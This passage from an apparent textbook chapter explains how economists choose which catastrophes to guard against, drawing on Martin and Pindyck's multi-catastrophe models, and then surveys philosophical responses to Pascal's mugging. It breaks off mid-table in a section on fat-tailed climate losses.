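Each measure passes the ordinary cost-benefit test, since its benefit of 40 per cent of consumption exceeds its cost of 35 per cent, but averting exactly one catastrophe is best. Once society has averted one, averting the other raises welfare from −3 to −2 before costs. That is worth only 33 per cent of consumption, which is less than the cost. The second measure is worth less because society is already safer. The money already spent doesn't affect the comparison, because both the cost and the benefit of the second measure are shares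 of whatever consumption is left.

It is best to avert both catastrophes if each measure costs less than 33 per cent, one if each costs between 33 and 40 per cent, and neither above that. At 38 per cent, welfare is −4.84 with one measure, −5 with neither and −5.20 with both. Complete protection is then worse than none, but someone who rejected all protection for that reason would miss a gain from averting one catastrophe, worth 3 per cent of consumption.

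### Other dangers as a reason to act

Averting one catastrophe is worth 40 per cent of consumption if the other remains, but only 33 per cent if it is the only one. Martin and Pindyck call the remaining dangers *background risk*. In this example, a danger that society leaves alone is a reason to do more about the other, which is the opposite of what the all-or-nothing argument implies.

Background risk has two opposing effects. If another catastrophe has already halved consumption, losing half of what remains costs half as many dollars as before, but each dollar is 2^η times as valuable. The loss of utility therefore changes by a factor of 2^(η−1). It doubles when η is 2, stays the same when η is 1 and shrinks when η is below 1. The same two-period example gives these results for other values of η:

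| η | Willingness to pay to avert one, if it is the only one | To avert one while the other remains | To avert both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 23% | 44% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 37% | 46% | 66% |

When η is 1, each catastrophe can be judged separately, even though both are enormous. When η is below 1, the all-or-nothing argument can be right. For example, if η is 0.5, so that utility is 2√C, and each measure costs 24 per cent, welfare is 3 with neither measure, 2.98 with one and 3.04 with both. The measures are therefore worth taking only together, as with the equal segments of a dike ring.

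The usual estimates of η make this case unlikely, though some evidence conflicts with them. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, acknowledge that the value of a statistical life seems to rise by only 0.5 to 0.6 per cent when income rises by 1 per cent. They cite work by Kaplow showing that such a slow rise is inconsistent with an η above 1.

### Choosing the best set

Catastrophes arrive at random and can happen more than once. In Martin and Pindyck's full model, consumption grows at a steady rate g, and each type of catastrophe strikes independently, λ times a year on average. Each strike permanently reduces consumption to a random share z of its previous level. The model discounts later utility at a rate of time preference δ. For η above 1, their rule for choosing what to avert follows in five steps.

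1. **Measure each danger.** For catastrophe i, let xᵢ = λᵢ(E[zᵢ^(1−η)] − 1), where E means the average over possible outcomes. This is larger when the catastrophe is more frequent or more severe, and severe outcomes count for more when η is high.
2. **Find welfare without any measures.** It is proportional to −1/D, where D = δ + g(η − 1) − (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ). The model works only if D is above zero, which rules out catastrophes that are too frequent or too severe.
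3. **Add the benefits.** Averting catastrophe i removes xᵢ from the sum. If society would pay a share wᵢ for this, the benefit in terms of utility is Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1, which equals xᵢ/D. The benefits of averting several catastrophes therefore add up.
4. **Multiply the costs.** A tax of τᵢ has a utility cost of Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−η) − 1. Each tax takes a share of what the others leave, so the factors 1 + Kᵢ multiply.
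5. **Compare the sets.** The best set of catastrophes to avert has the highest value of (1 + the sum of its Bᵢ) ÷ (the product of its 1 + Kᵢ). Averting nothing scores 1.

Adding catastrophe j to the set to be averted is worthwhile only if Bⱼ/Kⱼ is greater than 1 plus the sum of the benefits already in the set. This threshold can be high. Suppose η is 3, and society would pay 60 per cent of consumption to avert one catastrophe and 20 per cent to avert a second, which would cost 10 per cent to avert. Once society has averted the first, it would pay only 4.3 per cent of its remaining consumption to avert the second, less than half the cost.

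The best single measure may not belong in the best set. Martin and Pindyck set η at 2 and consider one large catastrophe and two smaller, identical ones. Averting the large one is worth 50 per cent of consumption and costs 33 per cent. Averting either smaller one is worth 37.5 per cent and costs 20 per cent.

| Society averts | Score | Equivalent permanent rise in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0% |
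| One smaller catastrophe | 1.28 | 28% |
| The large catastrophe | 1.33 | 33% |
| The large one and one smaller one | 1.39 | 39% |
| Both smaller ones | 1.41 | 41% |
| All three | 1.37 | 37% |

A government that started with the best single measure and kept adding the next best would avert the large catastrophe and one smaller one, then stop, missing the best pair. This happens even without a fixed budget, because averting the large catastrophe makes averting the smaller ones less valuable.

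In general, the only sure way to find the best set is to check every combination. Seven catastrophes have 128 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Some simpler rules hold when η is above 1. Society should never avert a catastrophe if the cost is at least as great as its willingness to pay. If willingness to pay exceeds the cost for at least one catastrophe, averting that one alone is better than averting none. For given costs and willingness to pay, very high risk aversion then makes it best to avert exactly one.

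### Small measures and partial protection

The ordinary rule works well when measures are small relative to the economy and there are not too many of them. US consumption was about $14 trillion in 2018, so the $1.2 billion a year that the country spent on air marshals was less than 0.01 per cent of it. If η is 2, a measure worth that much raises the benefit-cost ratio required of the next one from 1 to less than 1.0001. No realistic estimate of costs and benefits is precise enough for this difference to matter.

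However, many small measures can add up to a large one. Martin and Pindyck imagine a long list of identical catastrophes. Averting each one brings a benefit worth 2 per cent of consumption and costs 1.5 per cent. The ordinary rule is to avert them all, but theirs is to stop after 17 if η is 2, nine if it is 3 and six if it is 4. Averting 17 would take 23 per cent of consumption.

The examples so far also assume that society must avert a catastrophe completely or not at all. In the full model, the utility benefit B is proportional to how much a measure reduces a catastrophe's frequency. Because of diminishing returns, halving the frequency is worth more than half as much as removing the danger. If η is 2 and removing the danger is worth 40 per cent of consumption, halving the frequency is worth 25 per cent.

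The best plan then depends on how costs rise as protection increases. If the first steps against every catastrophe are almost free and complete removal is prohibitively expensive, the best plan does something about all of them, but less than separate analyses would recommend. If each further reduction costs the same share of remaining consumption, the best plan usually averts some catastrophes completely, ignores others and partly averts at most one. Diminishing returns to spending on each catastrophe are common, as in the dike example, so it is often more sensible to buy a little protection against many dangers than complete protection against a few.

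How society pays also matters. A referee told Martin and Pindyck that the ordinary rule would still hold if both costs and benefits changed the growth rate of consumption instead of its level. They thought it more reasonable to treat the cost as a share of consumption. But they also assumed that each tax takes a share of what the others leave, which favours large programmes. If the two 35 per cent taxes in the first example added up to 70 per cent instead, averting both catastrophes would give a welfare of −6.67, much worse than doing nothing.

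### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck illustrated their method by applying it to seven catastrophes. They set both growth and time preference at 2 per cent a year. The losses below are average falls in consumption, and the willingness to pay to avert each catastrophe allows for the other six.

| Catastrophe | Average time between events | Average loss | Cost of averting it | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Willingness to pay, η = 4 |
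|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly pandemic | 50 years | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Extreme climate change | 250 years | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 25 years | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% |
| Bioterrorism | 25 years | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Floods | 6 years | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Storms | 7 years | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 33 years | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

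Every measure passes the ordinary test at both levels of risk aversion (η), but averting all seven catastrophes is not the best choice at either level. If η is 2, society should avert all but climate change and earthquakes. If η is 4, it should avert pandemics, climate change, nuclear terrorism and floods. Climate change is included when η is 4 because higher risk aversion gives more weight to rare, severe losses.

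Choosing too many measures does much less harm here than choosing none. With η at 2, the best set is worth a permanent 28 per cent rise in consumption, all seven measures are worth 27 per cent, and averting only pandemics is worth 17 per cent. With η at 4, the figures are 51, 48 and 42 per cent. A government would lose a little by wrongly following the ordinary rule and almost all of the possible gain by following the all-or-nothing argument.

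Martin and Pindyck describe their inputs as speculative, and some of the choices depend on them. One estimate of the chance of nuclear terrorism in the United States was 50 per cent over ten years, while others were around 5 per cent. Their figure is close to the average of the two yearly rates. Averting nuclear terrorism would cost 3 per cent of consumption. If η is 2, averting it is worth about 1 per cent of consumption at the lower estimate and 15 per cent at the higher.

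The cost estimates are no more certain. Martin and Pindyck found no estimate of what it would cost to prevent pandemics, so they guessed. For climate change, they doubled the middle of a range of 1 to 3 per cent for complying with the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. Doubling the whole range gives 2 to 6 per cent. If η is 2, averting climate change belongs in the best set only if it costs less than about 3.4 per cent, which is within that doubled range. They also assume that the risk stays constant, although they think it is more likely to grow.

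There is more data on floods, storms and earthquakes, but the estimated losses may be too high. The estimates come from a study of disasters in 196 countries, which found that only the deadliest 1 per cent had a statistically significant effect on national income ten years later. The model nevertheless treats the average disaster of each kind as causing a permanent 1 per cent loss.

### A simpler test

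The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) notes that practitioners had not adopted the method and that accounting fully for every possible disaster might be too difficult. It asks whether governments must consider even the most outlandish disasters before taking major action against any single disaster.

They don't have to. When η is above 1, a measure is worth least when society has already averted every other catastrophe. If it passes the cost-benefit test even then, it belongs in the best set whatever else is on the list. Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Death and Destruction*, give a formula for willingness to pay when a catastrophe is the only one:

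w = 1 − [1 − λ(η − 1) ÷ (ρ(β − η + 1))]^(1/(η−1)),

where ρ = δ + g(η − 1), and β is a number that is higher for milder catastrophes. On average, a catastrophe leaves β/(β + 1) of consumption. Applying the formula to the seven catastrophes gives these results:

| Catastrophe | Cost | Willingness to pay if it is the only one, η = 2 | In the best set? | Willingness to pay if it is the only one, η = 4 | In the best set? |
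|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly pandemic | 2% | 12.5% | Yes | 14.5% | Yes |
| Extreme climate change | 4% | 3.3% | No | 5.3% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 6.3% | Yes | 3.7% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 3.2% | Yes | 1.8% | No |
| Floods | 2% | 4.3% | Yes | 2.2% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 3.5% | Yes | 1.8% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 0.8% | No | 0.4% | No |

At both levels of risk aversion, the measures that pass this stricter test are exactly those in the best set. But a measure can fail the test and still belong in the best set. In the example with one large and two smaller catastrophes, none of the three measures passes, although averting the two smaller ones is best. Every measure that passes the test does belong in the best set. Officials need to compare combinations only for measures that pass the ordinary test and fail this one.

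### Catastrophes that kill

The 2015 model roughly converts deaths into lost consumption. It treats a pandemic that kills 3.5 per cent of people as a 17.5 per cent fall in everyone's consumption. In their 2020 paper, Martin and Pindyck model deaths directly. They consider a pandemic that kills some people without changing the survivors' consumption, and economic crises that reduce consumption but kill nobody.

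They assume that the value of a statistical life is seven times what a person consumes in a lifetime, roughly the middle of published estimates. If η is 2, a death is as bad as losing seven-eighths of one's consumption, and a pandemic that kills 5 per cent of people is as bad as a 26 per cent fall in everyone's consumption.

| | Lower-risk case | Higher-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between pandemics | 50 years | 25 years |
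| Average share of people killed | 4% | 4% |
| Average time between economic crises | 13 years | 3.4 years |
| Average fall in consumption | 12% | 5% |
| Willingness to pay to end pandemics, η = 3 | 10% | 18% |
| Willingness to pay to end economic crises, η = 3 | 23% | 31% |

Background risk matters here too, since society would pay about a third less to end pandemics if there were no economic crises. The rule that benefits add no longer holds, because a pandemic divides people into survivors and victims. A government therefore has to compare the welfare from each combination of measures directly.

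The value of a statistical life, which is based on small risks, is the most doubtful input. Pindyck, in *COVID-19 and the Welfare Effects of Reducing Contagion*, calls it problematic for valuing lives saved in a pandemic. At the usual figures, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion. Society could not pay that much to save everyone, since the country's output over the next 40 years is worth $800 trillion, according to the 2020 paper.

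The case for spending more to reduce the risk of pandemics would hold even if the value placed on a life were far too high. If a life is valued at two or three times lifetime consumption instead of seven, willingness to pay is still 4 to 9 per cent of consumption. For the United States in 2018, that was $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year. The budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, was about $8 billion. Martin and Pindyck cite studies that found the risk of pandemics could be greatly reduced, though not removed, for far less than society would be willing to pay.

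### Dangers that could end everything

In these models, background risk makes protection more valuable because people survive the other catastrophes but are poorer afterwards. If another catastrophe could kill everyone, there may be nobody left to benefit from the protection. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) examine how the risk of extinction affects the value of the future. They argue that families can partly offset the risk of individual deaths by having children, but nothing offsets the risk of extinction.

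In a simple version of Growiec and Prettner's model, the population is stable, people care about their descendants as much as themselves, and humanity has the same chance M of dying out each year. Extinction risk is then the only reason to discount the future, so the discount rate is M. If each year of survival is equally good, the future is worth 1/M years. They conclude that a greater threat of extinction makes people less patient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

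In an invented example where this reasoning applies, danger A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, danger B has an 8 in 1,000 chance, and a further 1 in 1,000 risk is unavoidable.

| Society averts | Yearly chance of extinction | Expected future |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 in 1,000 | 100 years |
| A | 9 in 1,000 | 111 years |
| B | 2 in 1,000 | 500 years |
| Both | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years |

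Averting A adds 11 years if B remains, but 500 years if society has already averted B. A more dangerous B weakens the case for averting A alone, as Growiec and Prettner's conclusion implies, but it strengthens the case for averting B. If B's yearly chance were 18 in 1,000, averting it would add 450 years instead of 400.

The all-or-nothing argument is stronger for extinction risks than for most of the catastrophes Martin and Pindyck studied, because each measure makes the others more valuable. An analyst who considered A alone might reject a measure against A costing the equivalent of 20 years, although it would be well worth buying together with a measure against B. Averting B is worth 400 years even if nobody ever acts against A.

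## Pascal's mugging

Dangers A and B each had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. Multiplying probability by loss can support protective measures just as strongly when the probability is 1 in 10 quadrillion, if the loss is large enough. Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about a stranger who takes advantage of this by making up such a loss. Its name refers to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's 17th-century argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God worthwhile even if God probably does not exist.

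### A promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, described a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with a promise. His mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back ten times its contents, or 100 livres, tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, but Pascal thinks he is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100. The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can add any number of happy days to Pascal's life.

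1. **Cost.** The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal.
2. **Probability.** He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his promise.
3. **Reward.** The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days.
4. **Net benefit.** The expected benefit is 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶, or 100 days. After subtracting the cost, Pascal gains 99.

Pascal hands over the wallet because doing so has a benefit-cost ratio of 100, twenty times that of the best measure in the three-hazard example. If he had been more sceptical, the mugger could have made up for the lower probability by promising more.

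Pascal could have answered as he did about the money, by lowering the probability whenever the mugger raised the offer. If a tenfold larger promise were always at least ten times less likely to be true, raising the offer would never increase its expected benefit. Yudkowsky explained why the probability does not always fall this fast under a common method that gives simpler hypotheses higher probabilities, with each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halving its probability. A short description can specify a very large number. In arrow notation, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. Adding an arrow makes the description only slightly longer, so the stakes grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an artificial intelligence built to reason this way would act on the threat,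 whereas a person would laugh at it.

Some readers of his essay objected that refusing to pay might be just as likely to save the imaginary victims as paying. Another reader answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The two possibilities would have to be almost exactly equally likely to cancel out. With 10¹⁸ days at stake, paying has an expected value of one day if it raises the chance of the reward by 1 in 10¹⁸.

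The mugging is a problem for anyone who uses expected benefit to defend asteroid surveys. If the only way to refuse the mugger is to ignore small probabilities, governments may have to ignore the risk from asteroids too. If they count every probability, whoever makes the most extravagant promise can claim the whole budget. Newberry's highest estimate of the value of asteroid surveys has the same form as the mugger's offer, since it multiplies a very small probability of extinction by 10²⁷ future lives.

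### Ignoring very small probabilities

The most direct answer is a *de minimis threshold*, a probability below which people should ignore a risk however large the loss. In the 18th century, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very small probabilities to solve a puzzle called the St Petersburg game. A player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, but few people would pay much to play.

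Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, because someone who always maximises expected utility could end up destitute for almost no chance of a reward. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) reports that he suggests a threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion. With that threshold, the St Petersburg game is worth about $50, because only the first 50 flips count.

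Nicholas Smith's *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) defends the weaker position that people may ignore very small probabilities but don't have to. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) points out that on the reading Smith prefers, the threshold for ignoring a probability lies below the probability of the least likely outcome in any gamble with finitely many outcomes. The mugger's offer has only two outcomes, so this version would not help Pascal justify refusing it.

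Earlier writers proposed much higher thresholds than Monton's. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because a 56-year-old man has about that chance of dying on a given day and does not worry about it. The philosopher Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. The table applies three thresholds to some risks from the earlier cases.

| Risk | Probability | Threshold of 1 in 10,000 | Threshold of 1 in a million | Threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion |
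|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood in South Holland at the best dike height, per year | 1 in 125,000 | Ignore | Count | Count |
| Impact of an asteroid over 1 km wide, per year | 1 in 500,000 | Ignore | Count | Count |
| Fatal accident, per car trip | 1 in 3.5 million | Ignore | Ignore | Count |
| Impact of an unknown asteroid of 1–10 km after the surveys, per year | 1 in 12 million | Ignore | Ignore | Count |
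| The mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |

If the Dutch government had applied Buffon's threshold and ignored yearly flood probabilities below 1 in 10,000, it would have stopped raising the South Holland dike at about 5.00 m. At that height, the extra expected flood losses would have far exceeded the savings in building costs.

Monton's threshold is low enough not to affect any real case, but it barely stops the mugger. Pascal thought there was a 1 in a quadrillion chance that the man had magic powers, which is above the threshold. He refuses only because he also doubts that the man would keep his word. Kosonen notes that with a threshold just below 1 in 2 quadrillion, a person would still give up any certain benefit for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a sufficiently large one, which seems no more reasonable than paying the mugger. The forum post *Thresholds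 for Pascal's mugging* (2025) says that people have debated at length how to respond to such offers but have said comparatively little about how to choose a threshold on principle.

Ignoring risks below a threshold also leads to bad advice when safety is free. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) describes an analyst who ranks playground paints by their health risks alone. Two paints are identical except that one carries an extremely small risk of cancer for children with a rare condition. If that risk is below the threshold, the analyst must rank the paints as equally good. Using ignored risks to break ties would solve this case, but not one where the safer paint costs a cent more and would protect thousands of playgrounds.

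### One danger with 2,000 causes

Ignoring every risk below a probability threshold can also mean ignoring a substantial danger made up of many small risks. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would cost $100 million. The explosion could start at any of 2,000 valves, with a 1 in 2 million chance at each valve per year. Replacing a valve with a safe one costs $10 a year.

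| | One valve | All 2,000 valves |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability removed | 5 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Yearly cost | $10 | $20,000 |
| Expected benefit | $50 | $100,000 |
| Net benefit | $40 | $80,000 |
| Expected benefit with a threshold of 1 in a million | $0 | $0 if the owner assesses each valve separately |

Each replacement is worth five times its cost. But an owner who ignores probabilities below 1 in a million will replace none of the valves and leave the whole 1 in 1,000 danger in place. Each valve is worth replacing whether or not the owner replaces the others, unlike a weak segment of a dike ring, and the owner rejects each replacement only because of the threshold.

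One reply is that the owner should group the causes before applying the threshold, but it is hard to say which causes to group and over what period.

| What the owner compares with the threshold | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One valve for a year | 5 in 10 million | Ignore |
| One valve for ten years | 5 in a million | Count |
| Ten valves on the same pipe for a year | 5 in a million | Count |
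| All the valves for a year | 1 in 1,000 | Count |
| All the valves for an hour | 1 in 9 million | Ignore |

These rows all describe the same plant. The same question applies to driving, where the risk of death is below the threshold for one trip but far above it for a lifetime.

The owner could group causes by their result, because every valve could cause the same explosion. But if the owner described the explosions in more detail, as costing $99.9 million at one valve and $100.1 million at another, they would count as 2,000 different results. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a version called tail discounting that avoids this problem. It ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, except to break ties. With a threshold of 1 in a million, the owner ignores the worst one-millionth of the possibilities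 and counts the rest of the 1 in 1,000 danger.

Tail discounting gives the right answer for the first 1,998 valves. The last two together have a probability of 1 in a million, so the owner would see no benefit in replacing them. If an earthquake with a probability of 1 in 1,000 could do even more damage to the plant, it would fill the ignored end of the ranking, and the last two valves would count again. The value of replacing a valve would then depend on an unrelated danger. Kosonen adds that people who use tail discounting can be led through a series of trades in which they pay for something they could have kept for free.

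Another way is to group decisions. Pruss (2022) suggests ignoring unlikely extremes when choosing a policy rather than when making each separate choice, since small chances add up if someone faces them often enough. A policy of replacing all the valves would easily pass Monton's threshold, but a policy of paying muggers might too. If each mugger has a separate 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of telling the truth, six of them together exceed the threshold. Grouping decisions broadly enough to count real dangers can therefore mean counting the muggers' claims as well.

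Risks to many people raise the same difficulty. Suppose a chemical gives each of 100 million people a 5 in 10 million chance of dying. About 50 will die, but a regulator who considers each person separately ignores every death. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that the regulator must consider the whole population, including future people and the other chemicals they are likely to encounter. Nobody can predict all that, so the rule, which was meant to simplify decisions, becomes impossible to apply.

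Ignoring tiny probabilities can also produce bad results when many people decide separately. Kosonen imagines many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping an asteroid that will otherwise almost certainly hit the Earth. If 10 million independent systems each had a 5 in 10 million chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is above 99 per cent. But if every operator ignored such a small chance, nobody would try to stop the asteroid. The operators could avoid this by considering what they can achieve as a group, but then whether one of them should act would depend on how many others face the same choice, even if they never communicate.

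*Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) discusses a reply by two risk researchers, Aven and Seif, who defended thresholds as useful in practice. A threshold can save time, much as a household may be better off not researching its flood risk. But whether a risk is worth studying depends on the possible loss as well as the probability. A plant owner can reasonably decline to study a 1 in a million chance of a broken window and still study a 1 in a million chance of an explosion.

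The philosopher Martin Smith proposed replacing the probability threshold with one based on how abnormal an event would be. On this *normic* view, an event is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. A particular lottery ticket winning is very unlikely but needs no special explanation, whereas a mugger having magic powers would need a lot of explanation. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) give three arguments against his proposal in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*

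The division problem can return in this version. If 2,000 causes are equally abnormal, the normic view treats the risk that at least one occurs as no greater than the risk of any single cause. Critics object that risks add up. Martin Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, argues that reinterpreting the theory, particularly its idea of maximal risk, avoids their criticisms to some extent. But the plant owner's 2,000 small risks still add up to an expected loss of $100,000 a year.

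### Limited value, or paying the mugger

Pascal could keep all the probabilities and limit the value of the reward instead. Utility is *bounded* if there are fixed limits on how good or bad an outcome can be. If extra happy days can never be worth more than a trillion times one day, the mugger's offer is worth at most a trillion divided by 10 quadrillion, or one ten-thousandth of a day, so Pascal should keep his wallet. Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat, so refusing him requires a limit on how bad an outcome can be. The utility function −1/C, used earlier for catastrophes, has an upper limit but no lower one, so it protects against extravagant promises but not extravagant threats.

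Bounded utility is standard in decision theory, but it has odd consequences when the stakes are other people's lives. Kosonen discusses a choice between two options whose results depend on a coin toss. The first creates a large number of happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache on tails. The second creates far more happy lives on heads but gives two people a headache on tails. If the smaller number of lives already brings utility close to its limit, the second headache can outweigh all the additional lives.

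How close the world is to the limit can also depend on people whom no one can affect. Beckstead and Thomas object that good outcomes in remote galaxies long ago could not plausibly make it unimportant to greatly improve the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people.

"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" uses a story to show that every response to Pascal's mugging has a drawback. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9 per cent of the time. He keeps offering swaps, and each new ticket gives ten times as many years but has only 99.9 per cent of the previous ticket's chance of working. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than 1 chance in 10²¹ of working.

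The table shows what happens with one bounded utility function, chosen for illustration, in which x years of life are worth x/(x + 50).

| Trades accepted | Years of life | Probability | Expected bounded utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.0196 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 0.1665 |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% | 0.6653 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.9495 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.6% | 0.9911 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.9945 |
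| 6 | 1 million | 99.4% | 0.9940 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ | Below 1 in 10²¹ | Almost 0 |

A person with this utility function makes five trades and would refuse the sixth even if it offered a billion times as many years, because utility can never exceed 1. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *timid* if it can reject an increase in a reward, however large, to avoid a very slight fall in its probability. A theory is *reckless* if it recommends giving up any certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one, as expected value does when value has no limit. The remaining option is to reject transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. On this view, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

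Wilkinson defends the reckless answer, which he calls *fanaticism*. He considers a choice between spending $2,000 to save one person from malaria for certain and spending it on research with a minute chance of one day making infinitely many happy lives possible. He agrees that choosing the research seems absurd, but argues that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let moral choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

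Fanaticism also has problems. If value has no limit, a St Petersburg game whose prizes are happy lives is worth more than any prize it can give. Kosonen describes someone who owns a slightly better version of the game, with one extra life added to every prize. Whatever they win, they will want to pay $100 to exchange it for a new play of the ordinary game. Because they foresee this, they will pay $50 beforehand to prevent the exchange, although they could have kept the better game for free by refusing every offer. Kosonen judges the debate inconclusive.

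Even a fanatic need not pay the mugger, because the money could instead go to whatever has the best chance of an enormous benefit, such as preventing human extinction. A fanatic who believed Newberry's highest figures would spend it on telescopes. Very small probabilities would still determine how the money is spent, but the evidence for each probability would matter because the fanatic would be comparing the options.

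### When the estimate itself is unreliable

Someone could agree that a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance deserves its full weight and still doubt that Pascal's figure has any basis in evidence. The same doubt applies to ordinary estimates. An analyst should combine an unreliable estimate with a *prior*, which is what they would have expected before seeing it.

Suppose measures of a certain kind return $2 of benefit per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the estimation errors also follow a bell curve, the best revised estimate is

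prior average + w × (estimate − prior average),

where w = s² ÷ (s² + e²), s is the standard deviation of the true ratios, and e is that of the errors.

| Estimated benefit-cost ratio | Typical error (e) | Weight on the estimate (w) | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.001 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.00001 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.85 |

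The careful estimate of 4 supports the measure more strongly than the rough estimate of 10. When errors grow in proportion to the claims, a claim of 1,000 changes the analyst's view less than a claim of 10. The last row shows that an unreliable estimate does not justify inaction. A rough estimate of 0.5 suggests that the measure is not worth its cost, but the revised figure suggests that it probably is.

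The correction matters most when someone picks the best of many options, because the option with the highest estimate is usually the one with the largest overestimate. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Suppose every measure on a list has a true net benefit of zero, and each estimate has a typical error of $1 million. The highest estimate will average about $850,000 if there are three measures, $1.5 million if there are ten and $2.5 million if there are 100. Anyone who chooses the measure with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even though no single estimate was biased. Smith and Winkler recommended adjusting each estimate towards a prior before choosing. Without this adjustment, the best and worst entries in a ranking of life-saving rules are both likely to look more extreme than they are.

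The adjustment in the table does not resolve every case of Pascal's mugging. It works so well because a bell-curve prior makes ratios in the hundreds practically impossible. If the prior allowed for a few measures a million times better than average, the adjustment would reduce large estimates less.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story to test how far the correction goes. Pascal's friend Arnauld points out that Pascal may misjudge the probabilities, and that small errors matter when the numbers are so small. In the simplest example, half of all muggers have a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance. Pascal cannot tell them apart, so his guess is worthless, and the true chance that a mugger is honest averages about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶.

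Suppose a mugger offers enough days that, by Pascal's guess at the probability, the deal is worth 1.5 times his wallet. If Pascal guesses the higher probability, the deal is worth about 0.75 wallets after allowing for error, and he should refuse. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as many days, and the deal is worth about 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore refuse muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest. Allowing for error changes how large an offer must be, but in Russell's examples Pascal should still accept a large enough offer.

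Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to support a definite probability for a very improbable event, and that it is then sometimes reasonable to round the probability down to zero. The argument fits the mugger's case, because nothing Pascal saw in the alley could tell him whether the probability was 1 in 10¹⁶ or 1 in 10²⁰. It would not justify rounding down the 1 in 500,000 yearly chance of a large asteroid impact, which astronomers have estimated by counting objects. Evidence that cannot distinguish a small probability from zero still does not show that zero is the right number, so anyone who rounds down needs a further reason.

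### Losses without a limit

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that ordinary assumptions about climate change can lead to an unlimited expected loss, even without a mugger. Scientists have only limited data for estimating how widely the possible outcomes vary. This uncertainty can give the distribution of outcomes a *fat tail*, meaning that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as its severity increases.

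A simplified example uses the utility function −1/C and sets consumption today at 1.

| Consumption falls to | Loss of utility | Slowly falling probability | Expected loss | Quickly falling probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
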